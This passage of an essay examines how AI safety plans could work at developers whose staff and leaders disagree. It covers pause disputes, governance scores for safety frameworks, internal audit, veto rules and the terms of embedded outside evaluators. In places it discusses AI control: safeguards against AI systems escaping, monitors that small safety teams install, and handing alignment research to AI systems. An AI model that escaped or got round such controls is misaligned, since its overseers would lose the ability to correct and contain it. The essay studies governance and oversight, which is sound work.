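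The bias can also run the other way. Companies announce their pauses but have less reason to announce their refusals to pause. If fear of dismissal kept all but one of the 20 refusals secret, while the company publicized 24 of its 80 grants, the refusal rate would appear to be 4%. After the dismissals at OpenAI, The Indian Express quoted Wang as saying that she and her colleagues were not the first whom OpenAI had pushed out "under suspicious circumstances," and that anyone who raised concerns could be next. OpenAI denies ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. If Wang is right, OpenAI may look more harmonious in 2027 because fewer people dare to object.

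Some changes attract no attention because nobody involved complains. OpenAI removed Aleksander Mądry as head of its Preparedness team in July 2024 without a public announcement, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, and his successor's departure from the job became known through a LinkedIn post. Other problems become public only through an accident. For example, the message board that OpenAI's agents shared became public after the break-in at Hugging Face.

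OpenAI accounts for four of the seven rows, partly because Musk's lawsuit put its executives under oath. Disputes at Google, Meta and xAI may be just as common but leave fewer documents. Lotz relays an Axios report that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will safely hand authority over to superintelligent systems. Amodei rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI and disputed the reporting. Outsiders can't tell how widespread the view is, or whether it has affected any decision.

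This bias affects the comparison of forecasts because a list of public conflicts consists of decisions on which people disagreed, where a single-actor model should do worst. The position forecast did fairly well even there, so it probably does better on the many decisions that nobody contested. But all three forecasts are usually the same for an uncontested decision, and a correct forecast then can't show which model is right.

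## How safety plans could allow for a divided developer

The best-known plans for transformative AI describe what Magma, the imaginary leading AI company, should do, and assume that its people will do it. At a real developer, particular people have to agree to each step, and the disputes since 2023 show who has agreed and who has refused.

### The steps and the people they depend on

In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, Karnofsky (2022) wanted Magma to keep testing whether its alignment methods work and to use relatively safe AI systems for alignment research and for patching security flaws. He also wanted it to use any evidence of serious danger to argue for slowing AI development everywhere.

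Joshua Clymer's 2025 plan is more specific about timing. He advised Magma to scale up its models aggressively until AI meaningfully speeds up its research. Until then, it should spend most of its safety resources on preparation. After that, it should aim to hand safety work to AI systems it can trust, or to help bring about a long coordinated pause.

| Step | Whose agreement it needs | A case of agreement | A case of refusal |
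|---|---|---|---|
| Judge that danger is near | People who test models, and the executives who hear from them | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its tests | By House Democrats' account, OpenAI executives kept testing at speed after two employees warned them |
| Move staff and computing power to safety | The chief executive, research managers, product teams | Anthropic moved dozens of engineers in November 2026 | OpenAI turned down most of Superalignment's requests, by the team's account |
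| Slow down | The chief executive, the board, investors, staff with shares | Anthropic put off its next large training run | Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause |
| Share findings with outsiders | Research leaders, lawyers, the security team | Anthropic gave METR's staff wide access | OpenAI limited METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in |
| Hand research to AI systems | Whoever divides the chips; the researchers whose work AI would take over | Claude writes over 90% of the code Anthropic merges | Superalignment never got the chips for its automated researcher |

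Karnofsky's scenario starts when Magma has good reason to think transformative AI is near, but at a divided company somebody has to decide whose judgment counts. Suppose Magma plans to take emergency measures once the chance of building transformative AI within a year passes 50%. The head of safety estimates the chance at 60%, and the chief executive at 30%. Unless a rule specifies whose estimate triggers the measures, the company will probably do nothing, and both people will believe they followed the plan.

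These plans call for moving chips to safety work just when the capability teams would lose more by giving them up. Once AI systems do much of the research, the chips that run them do work that researchers used to do, so every chip that the safety team gets directly slows the capability teams. A company that intends to move chips at that point would do better to settle the safety team's share beforehand, while the capability teams have less to lose.

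The shortest delay that Karnofsky allowed Magma, six months, is about three times as long as the postponement Anthropic has announced, which came when Anthropic had plenty of money. A plan that needs a six-month delay therefore requires more agreement from investors and staff than any developer is known to have obtained.

Karnofsky hoped that Magma would share its alignment methods with competitors, but knowing how to control a powerful model often also helps people build one. A safety team that wants to share this knowledge and a security team that wants to keep it secret can both be doing their jobs properly. Karnofsky also suggested helping a government enforce agreements on AI, possibly by military means, and acknowledged that this raises many concerns. More than 600 people at Google asked their chief executive to refuse classified work, so Magma should expect some of its staff to resist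 such work.

The last step also changes who has power inside the company. Karnofsky imagined AI systems checking one another's reasoning until they took over much of the work of aligning their successors. By then, most researchers could no longer slow the company down by threatening to leave. Safety staff who want the authority to halt a system should get it before the handover, while management still needs them.

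### Why write for an ideal company

People who write such plans can fairly reply that they describe the best course and leave people inside each company to adapt it. Karnofsky counted how cautious the main actors would be among the most important uncertainties, so he didn't take good behavior for granted.

An ambitious plan also gives insiders something to ask for. If a safety team with an influence of 0.25 asks for a 12-week delay and management wants none, a compromise proportional to influence gives the team three weeks. If the team asks for only six weeks to look reasonable, it gets a week and a half. A plan writer who compromises before the bargaining starts therefore probably gives something away, unless the larger request would damage the team's credibility.

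This defense works less well for the order of the steps. Suppose scaling aggressively would give Magma a six-month lead over less careful competitors, and its leaders would then spend that lead on safety with probability *q*. A slower route would give a lead of only two months, but the company has already bound itself to spend them on safety. Scaling first gives more expected time for safety only if 6*q* is greater than 2, which means *q* must be above one third.

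For Clymer's Magma, which has a single objective, *q* is 1 and scaling first is clearly better. Given what happened to Superalignment's chips, someone might put *q* at 20% for a real company and advise against scaling first. These figures are invented, and they leave out the effect of Magma's speed on its competitors, which would count further against scaling first. A divided company may need a different plan, so an insider can't adapt Magma's plan just by asking for a little less of everything in it.

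### Plans for an unwilling company

In his 2025 essay "Ten people on the inside," Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, imagines a company where about ten employees take the danger of misaligned AI seriously but the leaders do not. Like a responsible company, these employees can gather evidence of danger, add safeguards against an AI system escaping, and study alignment. But they must choose measures that use little computing power and need little cooperation from their colleagues.

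This changes what research is worth doing, because a monitor that ten people can install without slowing anyone down may protect the company more than a better one that every product team would have to adopt. But a group that small is fragile. OpenAI's leak inquiry removed three safety researchers in one afternoon, and the same loss would remove nearly a third of Shlegeris's ten.

His colleague Ryan Greenblatt later sorted plans by how much political will exists to reduce the danger.

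| Plan | Who is willing | What safety gets | Closest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through a strong international agreement | Perhaps ten years of slower development | None |
| B | The US government, which helps American companies to gain a lead | One to three years | None |
| C | The leading company, which will spend much of its lead | Part of a lead of two to nine months | Anthropic in November 2026, in part |
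| D | Some 10 to 30 people inside a company that is mostly unwilling | About 3% of computing power | Superalignment at OpenAI |

Even plan D may be optimistic. *The New Yorker* reported that OpenAI's Superalignment team got 1–2% of the company's compute, though OpenAI had publicly promised more. Someone writing for plan D should probably consider what ten people could do with 1% of a developer's compute.

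Greenblatt's scheme allows for unwilling companies, but it still assigns each company one level of will at a time. Anthropic looked closer to plan D in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause, and closer to plan C in November, when it delayed a training run. Because safety staff can't know which situation they will face, they have reason to prepare measures that take few resources and can always be used, as well as more demanding ones for when the company is more willing.

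### Who decides under the safety frameworks

A company's safety framework should show staff whom they have to persuade. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median company scored 20% on governance. The table shows the scores for five frontier developers.

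| Company | Governance score | Who decides, according to the framework | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and the trust get reports | Whether the officer runs the process or checks it |
| OpenAI | 35% | Its leadership, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group; the board may reverse a decision | When the leadership will decide without the group |
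| xAI | 16% | Not defined in detail | Most of the procedure |
| Meta | 15% | A leadership team | Who can challenge it |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" | Which bodies |

Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for describing how they decide to go ahead or stop, but Stelling and colleagues found it hard to tell who makes the final decision or has a veto. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. In its February 2025 framework, xAI wrote that it "would" do certain things. By August, it had changed this to "may" and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards.

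The law may now encourage such vagueness. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, so a developer can reduce its risk of fines by promising less.

The scores measure what companies wrote, and Stelling and colleagues warn that a company with a thin document may have better internal practices than the document describes. Google, for example, has described elsewhere which of its bodies approves releases. A high score is also weak evidence of good practice. OpenAI got 90% for board oversight because its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and the board can reverse them, but nobody outside the company knows whether either has overruled management on a release. Anthropic's scores seem to describe its policy before the February 2026 rewrite.

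Better rules already exist, though no company has adopted them all. A company that copied its peers' best provision on each point of governance would score 75%. Some of the best provisions come from companies well behind the frontier, which can publish strict rules more easily because they are unlikely to need them soon. The Emirati company G42 has a four-person board for frontier AI that includes its general counsel and its head of technology risk, and the South Korean company Naver leaves the final decision to its board or the board's risk committee.

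### Internal audit

One of the weakest areas was internal audit, where seven of the twelve companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero. Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, had argued in 2023 that frontier developers need it. An internal audit team is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board. It checks whether the company's methods for managing risk work, while a safety team mostly checks the models. Banks and other large companies have long had internal audit teams.

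Schuett thought that auditors could find practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the danger, and act as a contact for whistleblowers. If OpenAI had had such auditors in 2023, its directors could have asked them whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through its safety review, instead of relying on Sutskever's memo. This probably wouldn't have alerted Altman to a plan to dismiss him, since auditors ask such questions all the time.

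But an audit team would not have stopped the staff from threatening to leave, because it gives a board more information, not more leverage. Schuett acknowledged other limits: auditors slow work down, senior managers can capture them, and they help only if they are good enough to recognize a bad practice. An audit can also check the wrong thing. Anthropic promised roughly yearly reviews by outsiders but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes," so a reviewer could confirm that the company had followed its procedure without asking whether the procedure made its models safe.

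### Decision owners, stops and clocks

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose rules that would work even if the people inside a company disagree. They want developers to record every consequential decision before acting on it. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who objected and why, who decided, whether the company could still reverse the decision, and, later, what happened. An outside supervisor would read the full record, and the public would get a summary. Only the supervisor would see the names of those who objected, so a junior employee could object without being punished. The record would also name any manager who overrode a warning.

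A safety plan could require a record of decisions and objections, including the small decisions that lead up to a release, such as which incidents to class as minor. Outsiders would then know who restarted OpenAI's training on 1 October 2026, and who answered the two employees whose warnings the House Democrats described. But a company can fill in the record dishonestly or late, and it may then list objections that nobody had time to consider.

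The supervisor would be a team that works inside the developer but that the developer could not dismiss. Several developers would pay for it through a common fund. The team would take any concern first to a named senior person, then to the board, and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each stage. One person on the team could stop any action on a short published list: starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set level of capability, or letting agents work outside a closed environment.

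Rosenbacke and colleagues take bank supervision as their model and also draw on its failures. The Swiss supervisor had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had voiced concerns for years, but it never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. So they ask developers to test a stop or admit that nobody has ever used it.

They also want each developer to publish two numbers for every new generation of models: how long it took to build, and how long an independent team needed to finish a review whose contents it had set in advance. Suppose Magma finishes a model every four months and one team needs six months to check each. After two years Magma has built six models, but the team has checked only three. A second team would stop the backlog from growing. Rosenbacke and colleagues don't treat any particular ratio as safe, because a short review can be better than a long one. They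 want the company to say in advance which open questions it must settle before the next step. The backlog, which they call review debt, can then lead to a pause without a new argument each time.

A single developer could publish the names, the numbers and the rule. The stop would need a contract that took effect only when enough developers had signed, so that the first to sign would not fall behind. The paper acknowledges that a developer facing a costly stop could withdraw or move its work to another country, and that lasting oversight would need a law. Three of its four authors also work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, an interest they disclose.

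Staff could also threaten to take their work elsewhere if a supervisor stopped a training run, as they did when they defeated OpenAI's directors in 2023. The contract would therefore have to cover companies that might hire the researchers as well as companies that might overtake the one that stopped.

### What embedded evaluators can see and publish

The nearest thing to such a supervisor today is the embedded evaluator, an outside safety researcher with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. It wanted evaluators to examine the evidence and publish their conclusions instead.

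A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted considerable control over what evaluators could publish. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* said that Anthropic had since become more open in the negotiations. OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo Research followed a month later.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
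|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Offices, hardware and systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, within an agreed scope |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Whatever falls outside the scope |
| Redactions | Narrowly defined; METR may dispute them in public | Confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavorable; Apollo may explain the effect |
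| Power to stop training or release | None announced | None announced |

Anthropic has no veto over METR's findings. This is an improvement on 2025, when Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies on whether they promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports and gave all of them zero. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews the company's work on biological and chemical weapons, is in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators need permission to publish.

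OpenAI's other evaluators also have narrow assignments. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyze models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though ITPro reports that it will also publish its findings.

OpenAI's term about conversations with staff may matter most for a divided company. Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo cannot publish information based on what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The rule protects the company against rumor and one employee's mistake, but it also gives management a say over the main way outsiders could learn that safety staff disagree with management. METR had proposed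 that developers allow private interviews with their staff.

Evaluators can also be late. METR published its review of the automated research section of Anthropic's August risk report on 5 November, at least nine weeks after the report came out. Nine weeks may be quick for careful work, but a company can make many decisions in that time.

Experts told Reuters they worried about evaluators' independence because the companies choose their own evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially. An evaluator that displeases a company may still lose the access to models it needs to do its work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists procedures for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and imposing cooling-off periods, which may help a little.

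Evaluators with no authority to stop a company still have leverage, because the company would be embarrassed to continue after METR had publicly called a model dangerous. California's lawsuit against OpenAI makes such a finding more damaging, since a court could see it. Evaluators can also strengthen a company's safety team by confirming its warnings. By Bendor and Hammond's reasoning, a chief executive has more reason to bargain with a subordinate whose outside supporter knows the facts.

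### What more vetoes would cost

Giving more people the power to stop a release makes it more likely that someone will stop a dangerous one, but also that someone will stop a safe one. Suppose four people judge independently, and each has a 60% chance of recognizing a dangerous model and a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a safe one.

| Rule | Dangerous releases halted | Safe releases halted |
|---|---|---|
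| One person decides | 60% | 5% |
| Any one of four can halt | 97% | 19% |
| All four must agree to halt | 13% | Almost none |

If any of the four can halt a release, the company delays almost one safe model in five. Investors would notice the delays, and managers would look for ways to keep releases off the list of models that need approval. If all four must agree to halt a release, the committee almost never stops one. In practice the four would read the same test results, so their judgments would be more alike than the table assumes.

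Companies could make false alarms less disruptive by keeping halts short. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest an emergency stop that only the independent body could extend, with a quick right of appeal. One person could then halt a run within minutes of an alert, much faster than OpenAI did in September 2026, though restarting it could require several people.

Giving more people a veto also gives more people access to the company's secrets. If each person has a 1% chance of leaking something important in a given year, the chance of a leak is 18% with 20 people and 39% with 50. Anthropic withholds its model architectures from METR for this reason. Korbak objects that some safety questions depend on the architecture. A company could address this by showing it to two or three evaluators who would review only the architecture.

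Vetoes can block safety measures as well as releases. Karnofsky's nearcasts suggest that Magma make deals with competitors, including mergers, to reduce the pressure to race. Any investor or partner with the right to refuse a sale could prevent a merger. Microsoft got a merger veto in 2019, by Dario Amodei's account. A committee could likewise block safety measures if a safety team needed its approval to move engineers, install a monitor or warn a competitor about a flaw.
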